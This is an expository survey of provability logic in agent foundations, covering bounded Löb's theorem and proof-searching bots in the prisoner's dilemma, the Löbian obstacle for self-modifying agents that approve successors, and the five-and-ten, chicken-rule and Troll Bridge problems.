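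Duclaux and colleagues use a specific formal system, S, which is PA plus two new constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the total number of symbols in its steps. In S, the assumptions about computable functions and about writing numbers hold, and the proof doesn't need abbreviations. They replace the assumed linear bound on proof checking with a proven polynomial bound of degree 16, which is much weaker but enough for bounded Löb's theorem.

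They formalized this in Lean 4, in about 159,000 lines. Some 96,000 of those lines prove the bound on the resources needed for checking, which shows how much work it takes to replace the assumption with a proof. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code in about two months. Lean checks every proof, so readers don't have to trust the agents, but they do have to confirm that the definitions mean what they should. There are ten of these definitions, on top of an existing library for logic.

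The formalization also exposed a mistake in the 2022 paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell. The mistake concerns a program called DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies your defection". DIMCID searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues refute the paper's claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. The claim seems plausible because CooperateBot never defects.

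Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" also has a short proof, because its first part is false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So if it is provable that DIMCID defects, then DIMCID defects, and by bounded Löb's theorem it does defect once k is large. This argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so DIMCID defects against everyone. This also answers one of the 2022 paper's open problems by showing that FairBot_k and DIMCID defect against each other when k is large. Critch's post on IndignationBot had already reported that IndignationBot likewise defects against everyone, including CooperateBot.

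Duclaux and colleagues consider all 78 pairings of twelve programs, counting each program's match against itself. They determine the outcome of 69, either for every k or for every sufficiently large k. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an open question about failed searches. All nine involve FairBot_k or a variant of it that searches for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

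### A match decided by symmetry

CupodBot_k, the length-limited version of CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It is FairBot_k with cooperation and defection swapped. The 2022 paper left open what happens when CupodBot_k plays FairBot_k.

Duclaux and colleagues answer the question for S without examining any proofs about the match. Exchanging the constants for "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof in S gives another proof in S of the same length, because the axioms of PA don't mention these constants and the axiom about the two actions is symmetric between them. (In PA itself, one would have to represent the actions by particular numbers, such as 0 and 1, and exchanging those would invalidate most proofs.) A search therefore succeeds if and only if the same search with the constants exchanged does.

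When FairBot_k plays against CupodBot_k, the two make opposite moves. Swapping cooperation and defection in both programs turns each program into the other and reverses both moves. The result is the same match with the players listed in the opposite order, so CupodBot_k's move must be the opposite of FairBot_k's. FairBot_k never cooperates with a defector, so FairBot_k defects and CupodBot_k cooperates. This holds for every k.

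Both searches fail in this match, although each program is looking for a proof of a true statement. CupodBot_k cooperates and FairBot_k defects, but S has no proof of either fact with k symbols or fewer. S can prove both facts with longer proofs, since for any given k each program finishes after finitely many steps.

### Why a failed search is harder to certify

If a search succeeds, S can check the proof that was found, and the work this takes depends on the length of that proof, which may be far smaller than k. But a proof that a search fails has to rule out every string of up to k symbols.

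Duclaux and colleagues use a self-defeating program, AntiBot, to show that such a proof cannot always fit within k symbols. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBot defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate, and S would have proved something false. S is sound, so the search fails and AntiBot defects. "AntiBot defects against itself" is therefore true, but it has no proof of k symbols or fewer, because AntiBot would have found it. A proof that the search fails cannot be much shorter than k symbols, because adding a few lines about the program's code would turn it into a proof that AntiBot defects.

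AntiBot resembles a length-limited version of Gödel's sentence, "this sentence has no proof of at most n symbols". *Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) constructs a sentence of this kind for each n. If the theory is consistent, the sentence is true and provable, but all its proofs are longer than n symbols. Adding the theory's consistency as an axiom reduces the length needed to about log n symbols.

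Most failed searches aren't self-defeating, and their failure might have a shorter proof. For example, DBot, one of the twelve programs, runs its opponent against DefectBot and then does the opposite of what the opponent did. FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with FairBot_k. To cooperate in return, FairBot_k needs a proof of at most k symbols that DBot cooperates. That proof has to show that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, and hence that a search of length k finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

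With no limit on length, the statement that FairBot defects against DefectBot is equivalent to PA's consistency. With a limit, the counterpart of consistency is ¬□_n ⊥, meaning that no proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. A proof of a contradiction can be extended by a few lines to prove any sentence, including "DefectBot cooperates". So if S can prove within k symbols that FairBot_k's search fails, it can also prove ¬□_n ⊥ for some n slightly below k, using only slightly more than k symbols.

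Nobody knows whether such short proofs exist. S proves ¬□_n ⊥ for each particular n, because that is a finite check. Harvey Friedman, in unpublished work from 1979, and Pavel Pudlák, in 1986, showed that the proof needs at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) also gives an upper bound polynomial in n. Proofs that short cannot check all strings one by one, so they use a definition of truth for sentences of limited complexity. Arithmetic can express such a definition even though it cannot define truth for all its sentences.

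The lower bound gives another proof of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If a consistent theory proved its own consistency, substituting any n into that proof would give a proof of ¬□_n ⊥ about log n symbols long. For large n, that is below the lower bound of n^ε.

The gap between the bounds leaves the outcome of FairBot_k against DBot undecided. If the proof fits within k symbols, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, FairBot_k defects and gets 3, while DBot cooperates and gets −1.

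### PrudentBot with a length limit

PrudentBot relies on a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. When the opponent is FairBot, this means proving that FairBot's proof search fails. Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper in April 2021, stating that bounded analogues of its results had yet to be proved. By then, Critch's theorem covered FairBot but not PrudentBot.

Duclaux and colleagues define PrudentBot_k as the program that cooperates if S proves, within k symbols each, that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Several of its matches depend on whether proofs of failed searches fit. The table gives outcomes for large k:

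| Opponent | If the proofs of failure are too long | If they fit within k |
|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | both defect | both defect |
| CooperateBot | PrudentBot_k defects, CooperateBot cooperates | the same |
| FairBot_k | both defect | both cooperate |
| PrudentBot_k | both defect | both cooperate |
| CupodBot_k | PrudentBot_k defects, CupodBot_k cooperates | both defect |

If the proofs don't fit within the length limit, PrudentBot_k remains unexploitable but loses the mutual cooperation that made it attractive. The unlimited version avoids this by using PA+1 for the check against DefectBot. Duclaux and colleagues say that with length limits, the limit can be raised but there is no stronger theory to move to.

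That seems too pessimistic. Duclaux and colleagues run all searches in S, but a designer could run the check against DefectBot in S with the added axiom that S is consistent. From that axiom, one fixed argument shows that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k, and substituting a particular k adds only about log k symbols. The rest of the argument for PrudentBot and FairBot should then carry over through bounded Löb's theorem when k is large. The program would still be unexploitable, because it would need a proof in S itself that the opponent cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues do not formalize this variant.

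### How large k has to be

No one has computed a k at which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate in S. The formalized argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every structure satisfying a theory's axioms has a proof in that theory. The theorem guarantees that certain proofs exist but doesn't give their length, so the threshold for k exists but is unknown. The threshold at which FairBot_k cooperates with CooperateBot also exists but is unknown.

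A rough calculation suggests that, even with all the constants filled in, the present argument would guarantee cooperation only for very large k. Suppose that checking a proof of ℓ symbols takes ℓ¹⁶ steps, and that the proofs to check have only log₂ k symbols. Checking then takes (log₂ k)¹⁶ steps, and k stays above this only from about 3 × 10³² onward. Checking may take far fewer steps than this bound, so cooperation could begin at a much smaller k. Brute-force search would still be hopeless well below 3 × 10³², since an alphabet of ten symbols already gives 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what the programs do without running them.

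Levine posed the missing bound as an open problem in September 2026. If a theory proves □C → C in k symbols, how many symbols can the shortest proof of C require, in terms of k and the length of C? Levine asks for a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard theory, and for an explicit threshold above which two copies of FairBot_k cooperate. He suggests starting by implementing the search in a weak theory for two given programs and tabulating the smallest k at which they cooperate. Results for enough pairs could also show whether the threshold grows polynomially with program length.

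## Trusting the proofs of a successor

FairBot needs to prove only one sentence, that its opponent cooperates. An agent that leaves its work to another reasoner has to rely on proofs that nobody has found yet, perhaps about questions that haven't come up. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this case. An agent "tiles" if it approves of building agents much like itself, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor.

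### What the agent has to prove

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T, made up of PA and some facts about the agent's surroundings. It performs an action b only if T proves "if b happens, no disaster follows", or Safe(b) for short. (Such an agent doesn't maximize anything, as *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out. Any action that passes the test will do.)

One possible action is to build a faster successor and leave all further decisions to it. The successor follows the same rule with a theory T′. Before building it, the agent must prove that building it is safe:

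1. Once built, the successor will perform some action b.
2. According to its code, the successor performs b only after finding a proof of Safe(b) in T′. So the agent can prove "if the successor performs b, then □_T′ Safe(b)".
3. The agent needs Safe(b) itself.
4. It therefore needs □_T′ Safe(b) → Safe(b), for every action b that the successor might choose.

If the agent could predict the successor's choice, it could check that one action and skip step 4. But the main reason to build a successor is that it will work out things the agent has not. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's Vingean Principle requires a result about trust to allow for a successor whose choices the agent cannot predict.

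Now let T′ be T. By Löb's theorem, T proves □Safe(b) → Safe(b) only if it proves Safe(b). Suppose the successor will choose among a thousand actions, 400 of them unsafe. The agent needs to prove the implication for every action, but if T is sound, it cannot do so for the 400 unsafe ones. Those 400 implications are still true, because a sound theory cannot prove that an unsafe action is safe.

This is the Löbian obstacle. The agent has to reject the successor, even though the successor may be harmless and exactly as reliable as the agent.

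(Self-improving programs also face a limit that has nothing to do with Löb's theorem. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, show that no program that always halts can accept exactly those updates that are real improvements.)

### How trust runs out

The obstacle disappears if the successor's theory is suitably weaker. Let P₀ be PA, and let each P₍ₙ₊₁₎ be Pₙ with the added axioms □C → C for every C, where □ stands for provability in Pₙ. An agent that uses P₃ can approve a successor that uses P₂, which can approve one that uses P₁, which can approve one that uses PA. After these three handovers, the last agent can't approve a copy of itself. It could still approve successors that use only finitely many of PA's axioms, because PA proves the corresponding statements □C → C for any such theory, but those successors can prove even less arithmetic.

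Starting with a stronger theory allows more handovers, but still only finitely many. Let P_ω combine all the theories P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on. An agent that uses P_ω can trust a successor at any finite level, so it could choose level one million and allow a million further handovers, but that choice fixes the limit. We can add P_ω's own soundness-style statements to it and continue up the infinite ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so every chain of this kind ends.

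A million handovers might be enough in practice. The more troubling problem is that each generation has to be weaker at mathematics than the one before, even though successors were meant to be better.

Two agents can't avoid this by trusting each other's proofs. Suppose they use theories T and T′, and each theory proves the soundness-style statements for the other. Then T′ proves that T is consistent. T proves that this proof exists, so by the soundness-style statements for T′, T proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T is inconsistent. The same argument works for a longer circle of theories.

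A limit on proof length makes such trust possible in principle. PA proves □_k C → C for every C and every k, as the previous section showed, so an agent can trust a successor whose proofs have at most k symbols if it can find the proof of □_k C → C. If that proof takes more than k symbols, an agent with the same limit can't use it, and each successor needs a lower limit than its predecessor. Whether the limits have to shrink in this way depends on much the same open question about short consistency proofs that leaves PrudentBot_k's matches undecided.

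### Endless chains, and what they cost

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also looked for chains that never end. One idea is a sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on, in which each proves the soundness-style statements for the next. If we simply gave each theory those statements as axioms, the sequence would be inconsistent, so the axioms need an escape clause. Roughly, Wₙ is PA with an axiom for each C:

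If no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then C holds whenever it is provable in W₍ₙ₊₁₎.

The diagonal lemma lets the definition refer to the whole sequence. PA can check the clause for any particular n, so if set theory is consistent, Wₙ proves □C → C, where □ means provability in the next theory. Each agent can then approve a successor that uses the next theory, and the chain of successors never has to end.

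The sequence is consistent because set theory can't rule out that the clause fails at some number N. If it failed at N, W_N would just be PA, and the theories before it would form an ordinary finite tower on top of PA.

The drawback is that all the theories prove the false statement that set theory is inconsistent. Löb's theorem shows why. Let Q be the sentence "every Wₙ proves that set theory is inconsistent".

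- Assume Q, and reason in Wₙ. The next theory proves that set theory is inconsistent. Either the escape clause has failed, in which case set theory is inconsistent, or Wₙ trusts the next theory and reaches the same conclusion.
- So every Wₙ proves "if Q, then set theory is inconsistent".
- If PA proves Q, then every Wₙ proves Q too, and hence proves that set theory is inconsistent. That is Q.
- PA can carry out this argument, so it proves □Q → Q. By Löb's theorem, it proves Q.

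In effect, every agent in this endless chain believes that the chain ends, without being able to say where.

Benja Fallenstein showed in a technical note of the same year that a weaker form of trust, in which each theory proves only that the next one is consistent, avoids the falsehood. This is enough to trust proofs of statements that a single counterexample would refute, such as Goldbach's conjecture. If a theory proves such a statement and the statement is false, the theory also proves the counterexample, so it is inconsistent. In a world that a program could simulate, an agent could therefore rely on its successor's proof that no disaster ever happens. It could not rely on a proof that someone will eventually find a cure, because no single counterexample would refute that claim.

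The 2013 paper's other main device, parametric polymorphism, keeps the same theory throughout. We add a symbol κ for some unspecified whole number, and for each statement C(κ) the axiom

if κ > 0, then □C(κ) → C(κ − 1).

So each act of trust lowers κ by one. The axioms are harmless because they are vacuously true at κ = 0, and if everything the theory proves is true at κ = n, then the axioms are true at κ = n + 1.

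Suppose the agent acts only if it can prove that no disaster happens in the next κ steps. It builds an identical successor, which takes over one step later and will act only if it can prove that the κ steps after that are free of disaster. The agent can conclude that κ − 1 of those steps are safe, and it checks the current step itself, for a total of κ. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The agent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve its own successor in the same way. Since κ could be any number, a plan the agent approves is safe for any number of steps.

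The theory must never prove that κ is greater than 0. If it did, it would prove □C → C for every C that doesn't mention κ, and so, by Löb's theorem, it would prove every such C. When the successor reports a proof of Goldbach's conjecture, the agent can conclude only "if κ > 0, then Goldbach's conjecture is true". The method is mainly useful for goals that the agent can split into steps and check one at a time.

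### Changing the rule for acting

Perhaps the agent's theory is fine and the rule that connects proofs to actions is too strict. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, gives two cases that make the rule look unreasonable. The first resembles the earlier example of the mathematician whose colleague announces a proof. A machine builds an assistant that searches for proofs in the machine's own theory. Although the machine built the assistant itself, it still has to check every line of the assistant's proof of A before it can act on A. In the second case, the machine has a short proof that some algorithm would write out a proof of A, but the proof of A would be astronomically long, so the machine can never act on A.

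Letting a proof of □A permit any action that a proof of A would permit fixes both cases, but Weaver shows that this isn't enough in general. The machine might prove "A or □A" without proving either part. It might also prove, for some property, that each number provably has it, without proving that all numbers have it. This happens in every consistent theory that extends PA. One example is the property of not coding a proof of a contradiction in the theory. For each number, either a direct check confirms the property, or the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. So the theory proves that each instance is provable, but it can't prove the general statement, which asserts its own consistency.

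We also can't delete "PA proves" from inside a theorem and expect the result to be true. PA proves "if PA proves its own consistency, then PA is inconsistent". Deleting the words turns this into "if PA is consistent, then PA is inconsistent", which is false if PA is consistent.

Weaver's own proposal adds a new predicate, "assertible", which roughly means there is a perfectly good reason to assert a sentence. The enlarged theory lets us infer "A is assertible" from A, but has no general rule for inferring A from "A is assertible". It proves that each of its theorems is assertible, including theorems about assertibility. A machine that is allowed to act on "A is assertible" can then handle the assistant, the very long proof and both of the harder cases. If the original theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible.

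The drawback is that the machine cannot prove within the theory that assertible sentences are true. People have to decide from outside the theory that acting on such sentences is acceptable, and Weaver's proof gives them a good reason to. Weaver also has to give up the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because with that assumption the theory would prove that a contradiction is assertible.

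### Keeping the belief outside the logic

The forum post *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that there was never a problem to solve. It describes the 2013 paper's notion of trust as a formal proof that the other agent's conclusions will be true. According to the post, this standard is too strict, because whether a theory's theorems are true depends on what its symbols refer to, which the theory cannot settle. An agent that acts on its own proofs already assumes that they describe its surroundings. This assumption is not part of the logic, and it applies to every proof in that logic, whoever found it. The agent can therefore leave the search for proofs to a subordinate with more computing power and accept the results.

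Demski replied in the comments that the belief can help only if it affects the agent's decisions. If the agent uses "everything provable in L is true" when it decides what to do, then it is in effect reasoning in a stronger logic, L′, which consists of L and that belief. It can then trust agents that reason in L, but not agents that share its new belief, because they also reason in L′. It therefore still can't trust a copy of itself. If the agent doesn't use the belief in its decisions, it behaves exactly like the one in the 2013 paper.

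The post's author answered that both agents could hold the extra belief while accepting only proofs in L. Demski responded that the agent then has to justify the handover in L too, which is the original obstacle. The author also objected that people trust their own reasoning, so a definition of trust under which nobody can trust themselves must be faulty. For Demski, trusting an agent means being willing to leave important tasks to it, which the agents in the 2013 paper won't do. Years later, Demski wrote in the thread with regret about having insisted on a definition that forces the obstacle, since the original paper had said only that Löb's theorem seems to create one.

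Demski's first reply still holds. Löb's theorem is about what a theory proves, and a belief the agent holds outside that theory doesn't affect what the agent does until some rule connects the belief to an action. The post's argument is stronger when a subordinate only searches for proofs and reports them, because the easy fix from the last section already lets the agent act on such a report. The post doesn't explain how the agent could approve a successor that will act on its own.

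### Logics of belief that block the theorem

Löb's theorem also holds for an agent's beliefs if they meet the same conditions as provability. The usual logics of belief meet these conditions once the agent can form self-referring sentences. They also include the axiom "if the agent believes ⊥, then ⊥", which means that the agent never believes a contradiction (⊥). The agent believes this axiom by necessitation, so by Löb's theorem it believes ⊥. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief fail in this way.

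Its remedy is to drop the assumption that whenever an agent believes something, it also believes that it believes it. This assumption corresponds to the third derivability condition, which Löb's proof needs at line 5. It is replaced by the weaker requirement that the agent may believe C only if its beliefs don't rule out that it *knows* C.

This blocks Löb's argument, but a simpler argument still leads to a contradiction for knowledge. The new logics keep the principle that whatever an agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows every theorem. Let D be equivalent to "the agent does not know D". If the agent knew D, then D would be true, and the agent would not know it. So the agent doesn't know D. That is equivalent to D, so D is a theorem. By the rule, the agent knows D, which is a contradiction. According to the paper, agents like us can form such sentences, so although the logics avoid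 Löb's theorem, they are still inconsistent for the agents they are meant to describe.

An agent that might believe something without believing that it believes it would also have trouble predicting its own later decisions, which would make planning harder.

### Agents that compare expected utilities

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* questions whether proofs are worth so much trouble. An agent learns about its surroundings from observations, and its conclusions depend on the probabilities it assumed at the start. A proof about the world depends on the same assumptions, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. This weakens the case for building an agent that acts only on proofs, though such an agent would still face the obstacle.

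Demski and colleagues therefore study agents that choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Löb's theorem doesn't apply to probabilistic beliefs in the same way, as Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013. They also define trust differently. One agent trusts a second if, given the chance, the first would not prefer to modify the second. The second agent can be a later stage of the first. They call their results mathematical sketches.

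The agents follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the response an agent would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. A policy lists one action for each possible observation, and a self-modifying action determines some of its later entries.

UDT 1.1 chooses its whole policy at once. It needs to assume only that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's value depends on what the agent ends up doing and not on how it came to do it. For each policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same behaviour without it and has the same value, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single decision and has no later decision to trust.

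UDT 1.0 can go wrong because it chooses each action separately, when the observation comes. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between, and knows which of the two rounds it is in. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and otherwise nothing. If it thinks it will probably press red in the other round, red is the better choice in this one, and it may end up with $5. Such an agent would have a reason to modify itself. A second theorem rules these cases out by assuming that if one policy is at least as good as another overall, each of its actions also looks at least as good on its own. But that comes close to assuming that the agent trusts its own decisions.

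The third theorem makes the agent reason about its later choice. It has five assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to just one other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Modifying oneself is worth exactly as much as pretending to, when one would make the forced choice later anyway.
- When the agent expects to make the later choice by picking the best combination of the two actions, it expects at least the value of that best combination.
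- The action that looks best at the later point, taken alone, is also part of the best combination.
- The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0, though it needn't know what it will choose.

The proof compares modifying oneself with not doing so. By the second assumption, self-modification is worth the same as pretending to self-modify and later making the choice it would have forced. That can't be worth more than the best combination of an ordinary action now and any action later. By the last three assumptions, the agent expects its later self to do at least that well without the modification, so it gains nothing by forcing the choice.

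The result narrowly meets the Vingean Principle, since the agent never has to predict its later action. Demski and colleagues compare the third assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The proof also uses the agent's expectations about its own expectations, but the paper gives no theory of how an agent could have these consistently. The restriction to changing one response is also severe, since a real program that rewrites itself could change all its responses.

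A set of research notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about the chess move. If the agent's estimate of the best combination can fall short by up to ε, the proof still shows that the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. The agent would come to trust itself fully only if that error shrank to zero as it learned, simultaneously for all the later choices it could tamper with.

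## Proofs about one's own choice that make themselves true

Two FairBots cooperate because a proof that they will is enough to make them do so. In the same way, a proof about an agent's own choice can make the agent choose badly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) shows this with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about how much money it gets.

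### Taking five dollars instead of ten

An agent must take either 5 or 10. Let A be its choice and U the amount it receives, so U is 5 if A = 5, and 10 if A = 10. The agent has the source code of this setup and of itself. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y". If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to find no such proof, since 10 is more than 5.

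Let S be the sentence "taking 5 gives 5, and taking 10 gives 0", in symbols (A = 5 → U = 5) ∧ (A = 10 → U = 0). For simplicity, suppose the search has no length limit.

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 5 → U = 5 | code of the setup |
| 2 | □S → A = 5 | code of the agent, since 5 > 0 |
| 3 | A = 5 → (A = 10 → U = 0) | if A is 5, then "A = 10" is false |
| 4 | □S → S | from 1, 2 and 3 |
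| 5 | S | Löb's theorem, from 4 |
| 6 | A = 5 | from 2, and necessitation applied to 5 |

So the agent takes the 5. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof of S spurious. The agent turns down the 10 because it can prove that taking it gives nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns down the 10. Searching for longer doesn't help, because Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that an agent with a limit on proof length makes the same choice once the limit is large enough.

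S is true, so the proof in PA contains no mistake. The mistake is using S to judge what each choice would lead to.

### What the argument needs

Lines 1 and 2 have to be theorems of PA, so both programs must be defined in PA. If the agent's code were not defined there, the agent might still take the 5 after finding a proof of S, but we could not derive □S → A = 5 in PA, so we could not apply Löb's theorem.

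Line 2 also depends on how the agent searches. A forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects that S could be provable without the agent acting on it. The agent might first find a proof that taking 5 gives 0 and taking 10 gives 10, stop searching, and take the 10. PA can't rule this out, because it can't prove that contradictory proofs don't exist. If the agent searches only for S, line 2 holds, but then it is hardly surprising that the agent takes $5.

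The objection is right about an agent that stops at the first proof comparing the two actions. Demski and Garrabrant's agent instead ignores every proof in which the 10 comes out ahead, so no such proof can stop its search. They admit that this is a slight cheat, since it makes the 10 only a default. An even-handed agent that looks at short proofs first will take the 10, because the genuine proof that the 10 is better is very short.

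That protection is fragile. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev suggests putting a long computation in front of the $10 payout. The honest proof has to go through the computation, while the spurious proof can skip it and may now be the shorter of the two. (If the long computation ends in a payout of 0, the agent may make the right choice on the strength of a spurious proof.)

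The order in which an agent checks possible payoffs can also determine which action it takes. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) studies an agent that goes through a list of payoffs for each action, asks an oracle whether PA proves that the action gives each payoff, and stores the first one that is provable. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Suppose its list for taking 5 starts with 5, and its list for taking 10 starts with 0. If PA proves that taking 10 gives 0, the agent stores 5 and 0 and takes the 5, which makes "taking 10 gives 0" true. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove this, so the agent takes the 5. If the list for taking 10 had started with 10, the agent would have immediately found the proof that taking 10 gives 10.

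This works only if PA can prove the order in which the agent finds proofs. Benson-Tilsen points out that if "there is a proof" always implied "the agent finds it first" in PA, the same steps would also show that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

In Slepnev's 2012 example, an agent chooses between action 1, which gives 5, and anything else, which gives 10. A helper program supplies the agent with a proof, and if the proof is valid and shows some action to be best, the agent takes that action. The helper looks only for a proof of "action 1 gives 5, and anything else gives at most 5". If such a proof exists, the helper finds it and the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and the agent gets only 5 even though it checked the proof and the proof was valid. A comment on *A model of UDT with a malicious proof searcher*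 attributes the danger to the helper's selectiveness, because the helper discards every proof that would not mislead the agent, and the agent acts on whatever is left.

Finally, line 3 reads "if" as material implication, under which "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the 10. PA also proves that if the agent takes the 10, it gets 10. Only this second implication matches what *would* happen if the agent took the 10, which is what someone choosing between the bills wants to know.

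### Taking whatever one can prove one won't take

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair, and Slepnev, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), proved that it works for an agent that can consult an oracle about provability. The agent follows these steps:

1. If PA proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action.
2. Otherwise, find for each action a payoff that PA proves it gives.
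3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Suppose PA proved that taking 10 gives 0. It also proves that taking 10 gives 10, so it would prove that the agent doesn't take the 10. Step 1 would then make the agent do something PA had proved it wouldn't do. If PA is sound, this can't happen, so PA has no such proof and the agent takes the 10. Line 2 of the table now fails because a proof of S triggers step 1, so Löb's theorem no longer leads to the 5.

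Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, describe an agent that gets the same protection without a separate step. The agent considers the possible payoffs from best to worst and takes the first action for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". If PA proved that the agent doesn't take some action, it would also prove that the agent gets the best payoff if it takes that action, since anything follows from a false assumption. The agent would then stop at the best payoff and take either the action PA had ruled out, which is impossible if PA is sound, or another action that gives the best payoff.

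An agent in Benson-Tilsen's model is guaranteed to find the best action only if, for every action, it begins with a payoff at least as high as any possible outcome. Beginning that way amounts to playing chicken.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the rule unappealing, because the agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Soares and Fallenstein show that their version fails when the agent evaluates another program's choices. Suppose a program always picks Low, for a payoff of 1, when Medium would give 2 and High would give 3. PA proves that the program doesn't pick Medium, and therefore that if the program picks Medium, it gets 3. If the agent evaluates Medium before High, it judges Medium to be the program's best option.

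*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* raises another criticism, about facts correlated with the choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose. Brain scans might let us prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving anything about its choice. Choosing 10 would mean picturing a 10, which contradicts this, so we could prove that choosing 10 gives any payoff we like. But a proof of that contradiction is also a proof that the agent doesn't choose 10. Slepnev's oracle would report that proof, however indirect, and the rule would make the agent choose 10. The criticism has more force against an agent with a limited search, which might find a proof of the spurious payoff and miss the proof that triggers the rule. The post also makes the fair point that the rule avoids contradictions without telling us what would happen if the agent chose differently.

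Demski and Garrabrant doubt that a little uncertainty would solve the problem, as people often suggest on the grounds that no agent can be sure its hardware works. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give an agent a new bad reason for its choice. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, in which case other things would go wrong too. If it goes left for that reason, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

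An agent that occasionally chooses at random, in ways it can't predict, gets real experience of each action. But an action taken once at random can have a different result from the same action taken out of settled habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, but nobody would hire a guard whose policy is to steal.

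### Troll Bridge for an agent that acts on proofs

The chicken rule has its own problem, described in *Troll Bridge*, a forum post by Abram Demski, who credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge with a troll under it. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as faulty logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and wading through the stream is worth 0.

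In the version for proofs, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. Eisenstat's original post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, uses a very simple agent, which also works here. Since wading certainly gives 0, the agent crosses if PA proves that crossing gives 10, and otherwise wades. Let K be "the agent crosses" and let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

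1. Suppose □X.
2. Suppose also K. By the agent's code, PA proves that crossing gives 10.
3. PA then proves that crossing gives both −10 and 10, so it proves that the agent doesn't cross.
4. PA can also verify that the proof in step 2 exists, and that the agent crosses if it does. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
5. From 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
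6. Dropping the supposition K gives X. Dropping the supposition □X gives □X → X.
7. By Löb's theorem, X.

So PA proves that crossing leads to an explosion. If PA also proved that crossing gives 10, it would prove that the agent doesn't cross, but the agent would cross. If PA is sound, it therefore doesn't prove that crossing gives 10, so the agent wades.

The order of the suppositions matters. In the post, Demski first supposes that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem while that supposition is still in force. A reader objected that this is the error from Yudkowsky's 2008 puzzle and asked whether the proof could be fixed. The order above fixes it, because □X → X is a theorem with no suppositions left before Löb's theorem is applied.

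The first reply to Demski's post summarized the argument using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem instead of Löb's. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means proving that its theory is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, the theory is then inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Conversely, if PA is inconsistent, it proves that crossing gives 10, and the agent crosses. PA therefore proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent, just as it proves that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA is inconsistent.

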